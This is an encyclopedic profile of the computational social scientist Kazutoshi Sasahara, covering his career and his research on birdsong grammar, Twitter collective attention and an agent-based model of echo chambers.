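# Kazutoshi Sasahara: from birdsong research to the computational study of misinformation

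## Education, posts and main collaborators

Kazutoshi Sasahara (笹原和俊) is a Japanese computational social scientist and a professor in the Department of Innovation Science at the Institute of Science Tokyo. Much of his recent work concerns false information on social media, including deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated videos, images or recordings made with AI. He trained as a physicist, and his first papers are about producing antimatter particles at an accelerator. For about ten years after that, he mainly studied birdsong.

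Computational social science is the study of human behaviour and society with large digital datasets and computer models. In *フェイクニュース拡散の仕組み* ("How fake news spreads"), slides for a study group on AI and elections, Sasahara (2020) divided its methods into computer models and simulations, analysis of digital records of online behaviour, and large online behavioural experiments. In an earlier version of the talk with the same title, prepared for Japan's communications ministry, Sasahara (2019) also listed the mathematics of complex systems among the field's ingredients. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to infer from any single part. For example, a traffic jam can form although no driver intends one. Sasahara applies the idea to communication among both birds and people.

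The dates below come from the Institute of Science Tokyo's *SASAHARA KAZUTOSHI*, a staff profile that the university updated in October 2025.

| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| April 1996 – March 2000 | Undergraduate in physics, Chuo University |
| April 2000 – March 2002 | Master's student in physics, Tokyo Metropolitan University |
| April 2002 – March 2005 | Doctoral student, Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, University of Tokyo (PhD March 2005) |
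| April 2005 – March 2008 | Researcher, RIKEN Brain Science Institute |
| April 2008 – March 2011 | Research fellow, Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) |
| April 2009 – March 2010 | Visiting researcher, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), during the fellowship |
| April 2011 – May 2012 | Researcher, Aihara Innovative Mathematical Modelling Project, Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) |
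| June 2012 – December 2017 | Assistant professor, Nagoya University |
| April 2016 – March 2017 | Visiting researcher, Indiana University Bloomington, while at Nagoya |
| January 2018 – August 2020 | Senior lecturer, Nagoya University |
| September 2020 – March 2024 | Associate professor, Tokyo Institute of Technology |
| April 2024 – present | Professor, Tokyo Institute of Technology (Institute of Science Tokyo since October 2024) |

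Other sources give different dates for two of these events. An old Nagoya University staff page, *SASAHARA Kazutoshi*, gives June 2011 as his start date there, which must be a mistake because the same page lists him on the Aihara project until May 2012. His slides from 2019 and 2020 give 2017 as the year he became a lecturer, probably because January 2018 falls in the Japanese academic year 2017.

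### Physics, then birdsong

As a master's student, Sasahara studied whether a single crystal of tungsten would make a good target for producing positrons, the antiparticles of electrons. Accelerator laboratories make positrons by firing an electron beam at a metal target. The atoms in a single crystal are arranged in regular rows. Electrons that travel along a row radiate more strongly than they would in ordinary metal, and this extra radiation can produce more positrons. The experiments ran at KEK, Japan's high-energy accelerator laboratory, with electron beams of 4 and 8 gigaelectronvolts. Sasahara was first author of a 2001 paper on the work and a junior co-author of two journal articles published in January 2003, one in *Physical Review E* and one in *Nuclear Instruments and Methods*. In September 2001 he also gave a talk on analysing the experiment by computer simulation. Simulation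 is routine in accelerator physics, so the talk is only weak evidence of an early interest in modelling.

Sasahara changed subjects between two consecutive annual meetings of the Physical Society of Japan. In March 2002 he presented the tungsten source, and in March 2003 he and Takashi Ikegami presented a model of how finite-state grammars become more complex. (A finite-state grammar is a set of rules simple enough for a machine with a limited number of states to apply.) By then he was a doctoral student in a department of general systems studies at the University of Tokyo.

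Ikegami works on artificial life, a field that tries to understand living things by building similar processes in a computer. Nagoya's old staff page describes the aim as modelling "communication as it could be", because studying only existing forms of communication is not enough. Researchers in the field often use agent-based models, simulations in which many individuals follow simple rules and the researcher observes the outcome for the group. In the papers Sasahara and Ikegami wrote together between 2003 and 2007, the individuals are artificial birds and the outcome studied is the grammar of their songs.

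In April 2005, directly after his doctorate, Sasahara joined the Laboratory for Biolinguistics at the Brain Science Institute of RIKEN, a large state-funded research organisation. There he studied recordings of real birds, mainly the Bengalese finch, a cage bird whose males learn their songs by imitation. His main collaborator was Kazuo Okanoya. The two worked with Miki Takahasi and the computer scientist Tetsuro Nishino of the University of Electro-Communications on ways to extract the rules of a song automatically from recordings. The fullest account of their method appeared in a data mining journal in 2009, with Y. Kakishita and Sasahara as equal first contributors.

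Sasahara's second birdsong collaboration was with Ofer Tchernichovski. Their first joint paper appeared in 2008, near the end of the RIKEN post, and they continued to work together long after it. The paper reports that the abnormal song of a bird raised in isolation turns into normal song within a few generations in an isolated colony. It won its four authors the Hurford Prize at that year's Evolution of Language conference. Sasahara was also the fourth of eleven authors, including Okanoya and Tchernichovski, on a 2013 *Nature* paper comparing how songbirds and human infants learn to combine sounds. With so many authors, his own share is hard to judge. He is the first author of a 2015 paper with both men on the development of rhythm in birdsong.

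The JSPS fellowship funded three years of independent research from 2008, and he spent the second year at UCLA. His American collaborators from this period were Charles Taylor and Martin Cody. With them and D. Cohen, he published a 2012 study that treats a bird's repertoire as a network whose nodes are song phrases and whose edges are transitions from one phrase to the next. He soon also drew networks in which the nodes were Twitter users and the edges were the ties between followers.

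### Twitter, Nagoya and Indiana

Sasahara's next post, which was unrelated to birds, was on Kazuyuki Aihara's mathematical modelling project from April 2011 to May 2012. His work with Aihara, Yoshito Hirata, Masashi Toyoda and Masaru Kitsuregawa led to a 2013 paper on using a stream of tweets to measure collective attention, which occurs when many people turn their attention to the same event.

In *Redesigning the Information Society*, a Tokyo Tech interview from September 2024, Sasahara recalls becoming fascinated by computational social science as a postdoctoral researcher. He says he began analysing social media data "at the time", which he places in Indiana in 2016. But the collective attention paper had already come out in April 2013, and by the end of 2015 he had published more Twitter studies, including two on sporting events with Y. Takeichi, Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita. The interview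 seems to combine the start of his Twitter research, around 2011 to 2013, with the start of his fake news research, after 2016.

Sasahara continued to study birdsong after he began working with Twitter data, and he pursued both subjects for at least five years. At Nagoya he belonged to the Department of Complex Systems Science, and the old staff page lists three lines of work: artificial life models of how communication evolves, computational social science with Twitter data, and the "action grammar" of animals, the rules governing sequences of behaviour. His entry in the grants database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), *Sasahara Kazutoshi*, shows that he led a project on animal action grammars from 2012 to 2014 and another on action grammars from 2016 to 2018, which continued during his year in Indiana. The database lists his 2018 book on fake news as an output of the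 later project and of two other grants.

Sasahara also met social psychologists at Nagoya. In 2015 he joined a project on moral judgement led by Minoru Karasawa. In 2019 he and Karasawa, with Akiko Matsuo and Y. Taguchi, published a Japanese dictionary of moral vocabulary that researchers can use to count morally charged words in tweets. Sasahara is also a member of Karasawa's current project, on moral values and social division, which runs to 2028.

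From April 2016 to March 2017 Sasahara was a visiting researcher at Indiana University Bloomington, where his host group included Filippo Menczer, Alessandro Flammini and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia. Nagoya University's *Kazutoshi Sasahara*, an interview published while he was a lecturer there, calls Menczer his mentor. It also gives the clearest account of how his interest in fake news began. He "happened to be there" for the election of Donald Trump and wondered whether science could explain how a society fragments. Sasahara and the Indiana group later built a model of echo chambers together. He also later helped translate Menczer's textbook, *A First Course in Network Science*, into Japanese. The English original is on the reading list for his Institute of Science Tokyo course, *Computational Social Science* (2026).

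"Fake news" is a loose term, and researchers usually prefer "misinformation" and "disinformation". Misinformation is false or misleading information, and it counts as disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. A false cure invented to sell pills is disinformation when its inventor posts it, but only misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on. Sasahara does not treat these terms as settled. Commenting on a law symposium at Keio University, Sasahara (2024), in *偽情報の問題の多様な観点* ("Diverse perspectives on the problem of disinformation"), opened by asking what the word disinformation means. He added that, despite all the studies since the 2016 American election brought the problem into the open, nobody had yet properly organised the findings and points of debate.

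### Tokyo since 2020

Sasahara moved to the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) as an associate professor in September 2020 and became a full professor in April 2024. In October 2024 Tokyo Tech merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University to form the Institute of Science Tokyo. His papers from then on name the new institution as his employer, but his department and school stayed the same.

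NII has been his most important partner in these years. Its researchers, including Isao Echizen, worked with him on a JST-funded project to detect deepfakes and limit their spread. Echizen, Noboru Babaguchi and Sasahara shared a best article award from the Institute of Image Information and Television Engineers in May 2023. In his work on social media, his co-authors have increasingly been younger researchers. He studied social bots (accounts run by software) with Wentao Xu, a doctoral student from the Nagoya years; the behaviour of anti-vaccine users with Kunihiro Miyazaki; and hate speech in India with Piyush Ghasiya, a postdoctoral fellow. Sasahara is usually the last author on such papers, which by convention is the position of the head of a group.

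Sasahara has also been a visiting professor at NII since April 2024, after two years there in a different role. Since January 2024 he has been a visiting researcher at the SmartNews Media Research Institute, which belongs to the company behind a Japanese news app. He also holds research fellowships at Kobe University's Center for Computational Social Science (since February 2020) and the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science (since March 2021). He has been an academic editor of the journal *PLOS ONE* since 2018 and an organiser of Japan's society for computational social science since 2021. From May 2024 to September 2026 he was a special associate member of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists.

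In October 2024 he won his largest individual honour, the social science prize at the 23rd Docomo Mobile Science Awards, for computational social science research on fake news. The Mobile Communication Fund's call for entries, *ドコモ・モバイル・サイエンス賞*, offered one award of 6 million yen per division for work that could help solve social problems. He had received an interdisciplinary research prize from the Telecommunications Advancement Foundation in March 2023, and in 2019 he and his Nagoya laboratory had won the first prize and the Hitachi prize in a contest that NTT Data ran with Twitter.

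Sasahara appears to have kept the same job in 2026. *Kazutoshi Sasahara*, his entry in the national directory researchmap, gives the same professorship in its April 2026 version and adds a JST project that he leads from October 2025 to March 2031. *People*, the membership page of his group, the Computational Social Science Lab, still listed him as professor at the start of December 2026. By then the group included two project lecturers, two postdoctoral fellows, a researcher, ten doctoral students and eleven master's students.

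## Birdsong as a system of rules and networks

Sasahara's birdsong work is mostly about the order of sounds in a song. He and Takashi Ikegami simulated how rules for this order might evolve. He and colleagues at UCLA measured the order in the songs of wild birds. He also studied how young birds learn it, in a collaboration led by the psychologist Dina Lipkind.

### Why a finite automaton can describe a song

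A male Bengalese finch sings to court females. His song typically has about eight kinds of note, grouped into chunks of two to five notes, and he varies the order of the chunks within limits. *Songs to syntax* (Berwick, Okanoya and colleagues, 2011) describes one real bird's song. This bird begins with the chunk *ab* and follows it with *cde*. He can then return to *ab* or continue to *fg*. After *fg* he can stop or return to *ab*. So he may sing *ab-cde-fg* or *ab-cde-ab-cde-fg*, but never *ab-fg*.

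A finite automaton, a machine that can apply a finite-state grammar, generates or accepts sequences by moving from state to state. In this example, the states are the points between chunks, and the bird moves from one state to the next by singing a chunk. Four states are enough to describe the bird's whole repertoire, and because some moves loop back, they allow an unlimited number of different songs. A list of which notes can follow each note is not always enough to describe a song's structure. In another finch's song, for example, the note *b* is followed by *h* in one passage and by a second *b* in another. An automaton can distinguish the two passages by using different states for them.

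Kazuo Okanoya, later Sasahara's colleague at RIKEN, had found that female Bengalese finches respond more strongly to complex songs than to monotonous ones, for example by building nests more often. The Bengalese finch is a domesticated form of the white-backed munia but has a much more complex song. Okanoya proposed that female choice had made the song complex once domestication removed predators and other pressures that had kept it simple. Sasahara and Ikegami built simulations to see whether this could happen.

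### Simulated singers and listeners

Sasahara and Ikegami published the first version in 2003, in *Coevolution of Birdsong Grammar without Imitation*. Each simulated male has an automaton that outputs letters, which stand for chunks, and blanks, which stand for silences. Each female has a different kind of automaton, which takes the song as input. She changes state as she listens, and in some states she interjects, as a real bird might with a soft chirp. Her interjection succeeds if it falls in a silence. She can therefore judge a song by how well she can join in, without memorising it.

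The 2004 version, by Sasahara and Ikegami, in *Song Grammars as Complex Sexual Displays*, starts with 100 males and 100 females, all with random two-state automata. Each time step runs as follows:

1. Each male sings to randomly chosen females. His total singing time is limited, so he can sing short songs to many females or long songs to a few.
2. The female interjects according to her automaton. The pair scores zero if the song is all silence or if she makes no mistakes, because the model treats a perfectly predictable song as boring.
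3. Otherwise the score is the average of three numbers: her successful interjections divided by 100 (with a maximum of 1), the share of her interjections that succeed, and the share of the song that consists of chunks.
4. Females mate with the males that score highest, and higher scores produce more offspring.
5. Young birds inherit their parents' automata with random mutations, which can redirect an arrow, add or remove a state, or replace the automaton completely.

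In one example from step 2,000, a male sang 13 symbols, of which ten were chunks and three were silences. The female interjected six times and hit all three silences. The score was therefore (3/100 + 3/6 + 10/13)/3, or about 0.43.

For about the first 3,700 steps, males sang short songs to many females. Then longer songs spread, the population jumped, and the females' automata quickly gained states. Sasahara and Ikegami measured complexity by linearity, the number of states divided by the number of arrows between them. A song with no branches has a linearity of 1, and more branching lowers it. Average linearity fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 over 10,000 steps. It did not fall much further, since a female cannot time her interjections to a song with too many branches. The same limit was more dramatic in the 2003 model, where females began to choose simpler songs when songs became too complex to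 follow. Males that sang at random or simply alternated chunks and silences scored poorly in that model. *Evolution of Birdsong Syntax by Interjection Communication* (Sasahara and Ikegami, 2007) reported that three types of courting strategy emerged in the fullest version.

These results show that female choice could have made songs complex, but they depend heavily on the models' assumptions. A pair needs 100 successful interjections for full marks on the first part of the score, which favours long songs, and the rule against perfect prediction favours branching. Researchers had seen female zebra finches chirp in time with a male's song, but according to a footnote in the 2004 paper, nobody had yet seen female Bengalese finches do so. The 2003 model also assumed that males with simpler songs survived less well. Without that assumption, songs still became more complex, but their complexity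 levelled off sooner, and Sasahara and Ikegami concluded that sexual selection alone was not enough.

A rival simulation produced complex songs with no preference for complexity at all. Kirby and Ritchie, in *Selection, domestication, and the emergence of learned communication systems*, tested a suggestion by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Their wild birds inherit a filter that lets them recognise their own species' song, and chicks learn only from songs that pass it. To represent domestication, Kirby and Ritchie switched off natural selection, since captive birds no longer need to recognise their own species to find a mate. Mutations then weakened the filters, chicks learned from a wider range of songs, and linearity fell from about 0.95 to 0.6. (They measured it on notes rather than automaton states, so the figures are not directly comparable with Sasahara and Ikegami's.)

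This account fits Okanoya's finding that Bengalese chicks can learn munia songs but munia chicks cannot learn Bengalese songs. It does not explain why female munias also prefer the complex song. Kirby and Ritchie could only suggest that the preference was already latent in the species. Since both mechanisms work in simulation, choosing between them requires evidence from real birds.

At RIKEN, Sasahara worked in the opposite direction, deriving rules from recordings. The method he published with Kakishita and others in 2009 builds only one type of automaton. Berwick and colleagues say that with this type, a learner can tell from short stretches of notes alone whether two states are equivalent.

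### A thrasher's song as a network

An automaton suits a song with eight kinds of note, but some birds have hundreds of phrases. The California thrasher, a large ground-feeding bird, sings for minutes at a time with only short pauses. For *Structural Design Principles of Complex Bird Songs* (2012), Sasahara, Cody and colleagues recorded one male in Amador County, California, one morning in March 2009. The 20 minutes of song contained 2,897 phrases, which they sorted by eye and ear into 182 types. A classifier trained on some of the phrases assigned 97.5% of the test phrases to the same types as the researchers had.

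In their network, an edge joins two phrase types if one ever directly followed the other. Suppose a bird with five phrases sings A-B-C-A-D-E. The edges are A–B, B–C, C–A, A–D and D–E. Two measures then describe the network:

- **Average path length (*L*)** is the smallest number of steps between two phrases, averaged over all pairs. Getting from B to E takes three steps, through A and D. The average over the ten pairs is 1.7.
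- **Clustering (*C*)** measures how often a phrase's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. A has three neighbours, B, C and D, which make three possible pairs, but only B and C are connected, so A scores 1/3. B and C score 1 each, and D and E score 0. The average is about 0.47.

A small-world network has tightly linked groups of nodes, yet any node can still be reached from any other in a few steps. To test for this, Sasahara and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks with the same number of phrases and the same average number of connections per phrase. The thrasher's network had *L* = 3.15 and *C* = 0.21, against averages of 2.98 and 0.03 in the random networks. The small-world score compares the two ratios:

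*S* = (0.21/0.03) / (3.15/2.98) ≈ 6.6

Any score above 1 counts as small-world. The paths between the thrasher's phrases were about as short as those in a random network, but the phrases were seven times as clustered.

The researchers also drew the network with arrows to show how strongly each phrase determines the next one. This table gives the number of phrase types with each pattern of arrows.

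| Pattern | Thrasher | Random networks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase before, one after | 35 | 2 |
| Several before, one after | 20 | 13 |
| One before, several after | 15 | 13 |
| Several before, several after | 111 | 146 |
| Nothing before or nothing after | 1 | 8 |

Of the 182 phrases, 55 (30%) had only one possible successor, compared with about 8% in the random networks.

These figures come from one bird on one morning, which is an obvious weakness. Sasahara and colleagues partly addressed it by recording two more males in the Santa Monica Mountains in 2012, whose songs scored 3.68 and 4.86. Three birds is still a small sample, and one of the new songs is not a clear case of a small-world network. Its average path length was 6.61, nearly twice the random value of 3.44, and it passed the test only because its clustering was about ten times the random level. The researchers wanted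 recordings of many more thrashers and of other species.

In the largest later test, *Sequential organization of birdsong* (2020), Zsebők, Herczeg and colleagues analysed songs from 176 male collared flycatchers in Hungary, with about 20 songs per male. The average small-world score was 1.7, but it rose when they shuffled the syllables within each song. A score above 1 therefore does not show that a bird's ordering rules produce the small-world structure. Sasahara and colleagues did shuffle the thrasher's song, but only to compare how common a phrase was with how many connections it had. They did not report a small-world score for the shuffled version.

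It is also unclear whether the network structure matters to the birds. In the flycatchers, small-worldness differed consistently between males within a day but not across years, and Zsebők and colleagues found no convincing link between the network measures and pairing success or survival. They found that older males' syllables had fewer different neighbours, and they cite a study of nightingales in which older males had longer average paths and higher small-world scores. The 2012 thrasher paper had suggested that females might prefer particular ways of combining phrases. It proposed playing them synthetic songs with different values of *L* and *C*, which would test the idea more directly than correlations can.

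### How young birds learn to combine sounds

The networks show which transitions an adult bird uses, but not how it came to use them. Lipkind, Marcus and colleagues followed that process in two finch species and in babies, in their 2013 *Nature* paper *Stepwise acquisition of vocal combinatorial capacity in songbirds and human infants*. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Sasahara helped design the research and helped run and analyse the Bengalese finch study, but did not help write the paper.

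The main experiment used zebra finches, whose adult songs are mostly fixed sequences. The researchers played young males a song with the syllables ABC-ABC. Of 87 birds, 17 learned it quickly enough to continue, and the researchers then switched them to ACB-ACB. These birds could already sing all three syllables, so they had to learn only three new transitions: A to C, C to B and B to A.

Eight of the 17 birds succeeded, after 17 days on average. They added the transitions one at a time, about six days apart on average, and sang each new transition thousands of times before the next appeared. Five of the others learned part of the new song, most lacking just one transition. In a second task, birds had to insert a new syllable B between repeated As. They first sang B only at the beginning or end of the string, and began singing it in the middle as soon as they had learned both the A-to-B and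 B-to-A transitions.

The review *Sequence and hierarchy in vocal rhythms and phonology* describes the retraining result as one of the most surprising of the decade. If zebra finches could combine syllables freely, they should have learned the new order easily.

In the Bengalese finch study, the researchers checked whether the same thing happens without retraining. Adult Bengalese finches sing some pairs of syllables in both orders. In the seven such pairs they tracked, the second order appeared on average about 18 days after the first, which suggests that young birds add transitions over time rather than starting with many and dropping some. Later in development, the eight birds added 15 transitions between different syllables and dropped six.

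For the human part, the researchers used existing transcripts of nine American infants' babbling. They found no change with age in how often the infants repeated a syllable, as in "ba-ba-ba". A trend appeared only when they lined up the data by the date each syllable first occurred. Infants mostly repeated a new syllable at first, then combined it with others over the next 20 to 30 weeks.

The evidence from infants is weaker than the evidence from birds, because nobody retrained the infants. In Ravn's news report on the paper, the language researcher Michael Frank called the infant analyses "suggestive" and said the hypothesis needed an experimental test. The psychologist Michael Goldstein pointed to the small samples and doubted that results from two finch species would hold for songbirds in general.

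Lipkind and several of the same colleagues, without Sasahara, later made the task harder by changing the sounds as well as their order (Lipkind, Zai and colleagues, 2017, *Songbirds work around computational complexity by learning song vocabulary independently of sequence*). The zebra finches corrected the sounds first. Birds that knew ABC and then heard ACB with a higher-pitched C began by singing ABC with the higher C, a song they had never heard. In another task, six of seven birds matched a syllable to the closest pitch in the new song even though it was in the wrong position. Of 26 birds across all the tasks, 20 moved towards the correct order, but only four reached it completely. By learning the sounds separately, a bird is left with errors of order but avoids searching through every combination of sound and position.

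### The comparison with human syntax

This work invites comparison with human language, but linguists have objected to taking the comparison too far. Berwick and colleagues, who include Okanoya, argue that birdsong lacks the structure of human syntax. People can put one sentence inside another, as in "the starling the cats want was tired". "The starling" goes with "was" and "the cats" with "want", so the listener must remember the first subject until its verb arrives. In principle such nesting has no fixed limit, so a machine with a fixed number of states cannot track it at every depth. Bengalese finches reuse chunks in different parts of a song but do not put chunks inside other chunks.

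The second difference is that rearranging words can produce a new meaning, while a rearranged song still serves to attract a mate or warn off a rival. Berwick and colleagues therefore compare birdsong with the sound patterns of language, such as the rule that allows "plast" as an English word but not "ptak". A finite automaton can describe those patterns too.

The objection counts against some of Sasahara's early wording. In their 2003 paper, he and Ikegami treat birdsong as analogous to human language because both combine a limited set of elements "recursively". But the loops in a finch's automaton only repeat chunks, which is much simpler than nesting one sentence inside another. The objection does not affect the simulations, which need only loops and branches, or the 2013 study, which compares song with babbling rather than with sentences. The thrasher paper notes that human languages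 also form small-world networks, but many biological and technological systems do too, so the resemblance is not evidence of syntax.

Researchers still disagree about what other birds can do. An *Editorial overview* of a 2018 journal issue on the evolution of language reports Carel ten Cate's view that the extent of grammar learning in birds remains unsettled. In the same issue, Michael Griesser, David Wheatcroft and Toshitaka Suzuki argue that two species combine calls into messages whose meaning depends on the parts. Bolhuis, Beckers and colleagues (2018) respond to claims of this kind in *Meaningful syntactic structure in songbird vocalizations?*, arguing that such call sequences are quite unlike human language. Sasahara's models of courtship song do not cover calls.

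## Twitter as data and the echo chamber model

Sasahara's first large study of people examined when they tweet, to measure collective attention, which can build suddenly or over a whole day. Sasahara, Hirata and colleagues (2013) collected 493,001,412 tweets from 438,464 users, most of them Japanese, for *Quantifying Collective Attention from Tweet Stream*. They started with ten celebrities, added the users who had replied to them or retweeted (forwarded) their tweets, and then repeated the step with the new users. The sample was equal to about 1.5% of Japan's 30 million active users at the time, but it was not random, because this method favoured people who interact with others on Twitter.

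### Measuring an unusual day

On a normal day, Japanese tweeting peaks in the early morning, at noon and in the late evening. The researchers counted the tweets in each half hour and divided by the day's total, which gave 48 shares adding up to 1. They then compared these shares with the average for the year, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Sasahara, Hirata and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Collective Attention and Dynamics of RT Networks*, a Japanese conference version of the study, give the formula:

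*JS*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *KL*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *KL*(*Q*, *M*), where *KL*(*P*, *M*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

Here *P* is the average day, *Q* is the day in question, *M* is the midpoint between them, and *pᵢ* and *mᵢ* are the shares for half hour *i*. The score is 0 if the two days have the same shape and cannot exceed 1. Suppose a day had only two periods and people normally sent half their tweets in each. If an event changed the split to 25% and 75%, the score would be about 0.049.

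The formula uses only each half hour's share of the day's tweets, so a day with twice as many tweets in every half hour would score zero. The method therefore detects changes in the day's rhythm, whatever the volume. It also reduces the work, because the researchers needed to analyse the words only on the days that stood out.

Weekends and holidays score higher than weekdays even without a notable event, because people keep different hours. The researchers therefore set the threshold at 0.005, more than three standard deviations above the average for non-working days. They found 34 unusual days in 2010 and 26 in 2011. They looked for nouns that people were using much more than they had the day before to identify the cause of each.

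The highest score of 2011 was 0.060, on March 11, the day of the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami. "Blackout" appeared 564 times as often as during the same hours the day before, and "tsunami" 297 times as often. "Earthquake" appeared only 44 times as often, because people had already been tweeting about the foreshocks. Attention usually faded within hours, but the score stayed above the threshold for five days in a row (four, according to the conference version), the only time this happened in the two years.

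Less serious events also stood out. When the animated film *Castle in the Sky* aired on television on December 9, 2011, viewers tweeted the spell "Balse!" as the characters spoke it. They set a record for tweets per second, although the day scored only 0.007.

For four events, the researchers also drew networks linking two users if one retweeted the other. The table shows how many times more tweets and retweets contained the event's keywords than on the day before.

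| Event | Increase in tweets | Increase in retweets | Users in retweet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku earthquake | 121× | 117× | 27,340 |
| Women's World Cup final | 64× | 29× | 9,277 |
| *Castle in the Sky* | 103× | 5× | 1,183 |
| Lunar eclipse | 24× | 18× | 893 |

After the earthquake, retweets joined a large share of these users into one connected group, while the film's viewers mostly typed the same word separately. Sasahara and colleagues concluded that strong attention involves chains of retweets, while moderate attention comes mainly from people tweeting on their own. Four events are a small sample, and the eclipse fits the pattern only partly. It produced no large connected group, but its retweets rose almost as much as its tweets. The most retweeted person after the earthquake was an ordinary user with about 200 followers, who had posted lessons from the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji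 earthquake.

The method cannot easily separate two events on the same day, and it can only describe attention afterwards, not predict it. On nine of the unusual days, the rhythm changed because Twitter broke down and people could not tweet.

### The 2016 election and the turn to fake news

Retweet networks can also show divisions between people, which began to interest Sasahara during his year at Indiana University. In his interview with Nagoya University, he describes Donald Trump's victory as coming "out of a storm of fake news". He wanted to explain the division and also to create technology that would limit the spread of false information. The interview includes a map of retweets during the election, taken from his 2018 book, with liberal users on one side and conservative users on the other.

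Sasahara calls echo chambers a "breeding ground" for fake news. An echo chamber is a cluster of like-minded users who are connected mostly to one another and so mostly see opinions like their own. His first project with the Indiana researchers was about how these clusters form, not about the false stories themselves.

Sasahara, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) presented the first version of their model at a Japanese conference, in *Emergent Dynamics of Echo Chambers*. It combines bounded confidence, the assumption that people are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own, with a model of how information spreads when users have limited attention, which Filippo Menczer, Alessandro Flammini and others had published in 2012. Wen Chen and Hao Peng joined the team for the full version. It appeared as a preprint in May 2019, *On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers*, and then as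 a journal article under a new title, *Social influence and unfollowing accelerate the emergence of echo chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

### How the model works

The model is agent-based. Each simulated user has an opinion between −1 and 1 and at first follows other users at random. At every step, the simulation picks one user, who does the following:

1. **Reads the screen.** It shows the latest messages from the people the user follows. Each message carries an opinion, also between −1 and 1.
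2. **Updates their opinion.** The user ignores messages that are too far from their own view and moves towards the average of the others.
3. **Posts something.** The user either reposts one of the agreeable messages or writes a new one that expresses their own opinion.
4. **Sometimes unfollows someone.** With a set probability, the user drops the author of a disagreeable message and follows somebody new, so the total number of ties stays the same.

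The formula for the second step is

*o*(new) = *o* + *μ* × Σ(*mⱼ* − *o*) / *n*

where *o* is the user's opinion and the sum covers the *n* messages *mⱼ* that lie within the tolerance *ε* of it. The influence *μ* sets how far the user moves.

For example, a user with opinion 0.2, tolerance 0.4 and influence 0.5 might see messages of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6. The first two are within 0.4 of the user's opinion and differ from it by −0.1 and +0.3, an average of +0.1. The user moves half that distance, to 0.25. The third message is 0.8 away and has no effect on the user's opinion, but the user may now unfollow its author.

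The researchers tried three ways of choosing the new contact:

- **Random:** the user follows anyone in the network.
- **Repost:** the user follows the original author of a message that a friend reposted.
- **Recommendation:** the user follows someone the platform suggests because their opinions are similar.

In this model, each user's opinion moves towards nearby opinions and ignores distant ones, so separate camps form even though no message pushes a user's opinion away.

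### What happened in the simulations

In the 2017 version, with 100 users and 400 ties, the network had split into two clusters by step 2,000, and the opinions on users' screens had become much less varied. In the full version, influence and unfollowing reinforced each other. Complete segregation came about ten times sooner when both were fairly strong than when either was weak, but even small amounts of both eventually produced it.

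Recommending like-minded users as new contacts more than doubled the speed of segregation, but choosing contacts at random led to the same kind of segregated network. Users who choose at random may well pick someone they disagree with, but they can drop that person later, while they keep contacts for as long as they agree with them. Ties between users who disagree therefore disappear one by one.

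The more realistic ways of choosing made the networks look more like real ones. They produced a few users with very many followers, and many closed triads. In a closed triad, A follows B, B follows C, and A also follows C, so A can receive C's message twice. The researchers regard these repeated messages as the literal echoes in an echo chamber.

A newer kind of simulation also suggests that changing ties are important. In *DynamiX*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate the most influential users, and attitudes polarised faster when users could change whom they followed than when the network was fixed. But the simulator recommends like-minded accounts to the influential users, so some of the clustering comes from its design.

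The Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University hosts a public demonstration of Sasahara's model. Peng explains in *How echo chambers emerge from social media* that each dot is a user, coloured by political opinion and sized by popularity. Visitors can change three parameters and watch the network split.

### The test on election tweets

The team tested the model on tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. They used a network of 18,470 users joined by 48,365 retweet ties, which earlier research had shown to be divided into conservatives and progressives. They took the rate of reposting and the length of the screen from earlier studies, then searched for the values of influence and tolerance that fitted best, which were 0.015 and 0.65 respectively.

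If the simulation runs long enough, the model always ends with no ties between users who disagree by more than the tolerance. The real network still had some ties between the two camps, so the researchers stopped the simulation when its retweet network was as segregated as the real one. The match in segregation is therefore not evidence for the model, which can be tested only on the other measures.

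The main measure was the distance between the opinions of pairs of users. For real users, the researchers estimated this from the 20 most popular political hashtags. They could not use the existing "liberal" and "conservative" labels because earlier researchers had derived those from the network itself. In both the simulation and the data, the distribution of distances had two peaks, one at small distances for pairs in the same camp and one at large distances for pairs in opposite camps.

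This is a weak test because any population with two opposed camps would show two such peaks, and the researchers had already chosen a tolerance that produced two camps. The data also cover only six weeks, so they cannot show whether unfollowing created the division or people arrived on Twitter already divided. In a separate simulation, the team started from part of a real follower network, with 14,818 users, and that network also split. The result is therefore less likely to depend on an artificial starting network, but the team did not compare the simulation's final state with what those users later did.

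Other data give some support to the unfollowing step. Tokita, Guess and Tarnita (2021), in *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades*, found that Twitter users in more polarised news environments lost ties across political lines more often than chance would predict. But in their model, people drop contacts who got them excited about news they later judge unimportant, without knowing those contacts' politics. People in the resulting networks also share less news, so they miss stories they would have cared about.

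### Are echo chambers inevitable?

*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, the revised preprint, calls echo chambers "somewhat inevitable" because they follow from ordinary human tendencies that social media make easy to act on. The model's rules almost guarantee this outcome, since users can always cut ties to people they disagree with and have no reason to restore them. The outcome also depends on how much disagreement users tolerate. In bounded confidence models, people who tolerate a wide enough range of opinions end up in a single group.

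Whether real users live in echo chambers is much less certain. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The review reports that studies of online networks tend to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything a person reads and watches tend not to. Someone who retweets only one side may still see the other side on television. Sasahara's team tested their model on retweets, the kind of data most likely to show a division. *Echo chamber dynamics on social media* (2026) attributes the mixed results partly to the concept being too complex to reduce to one testable claim.

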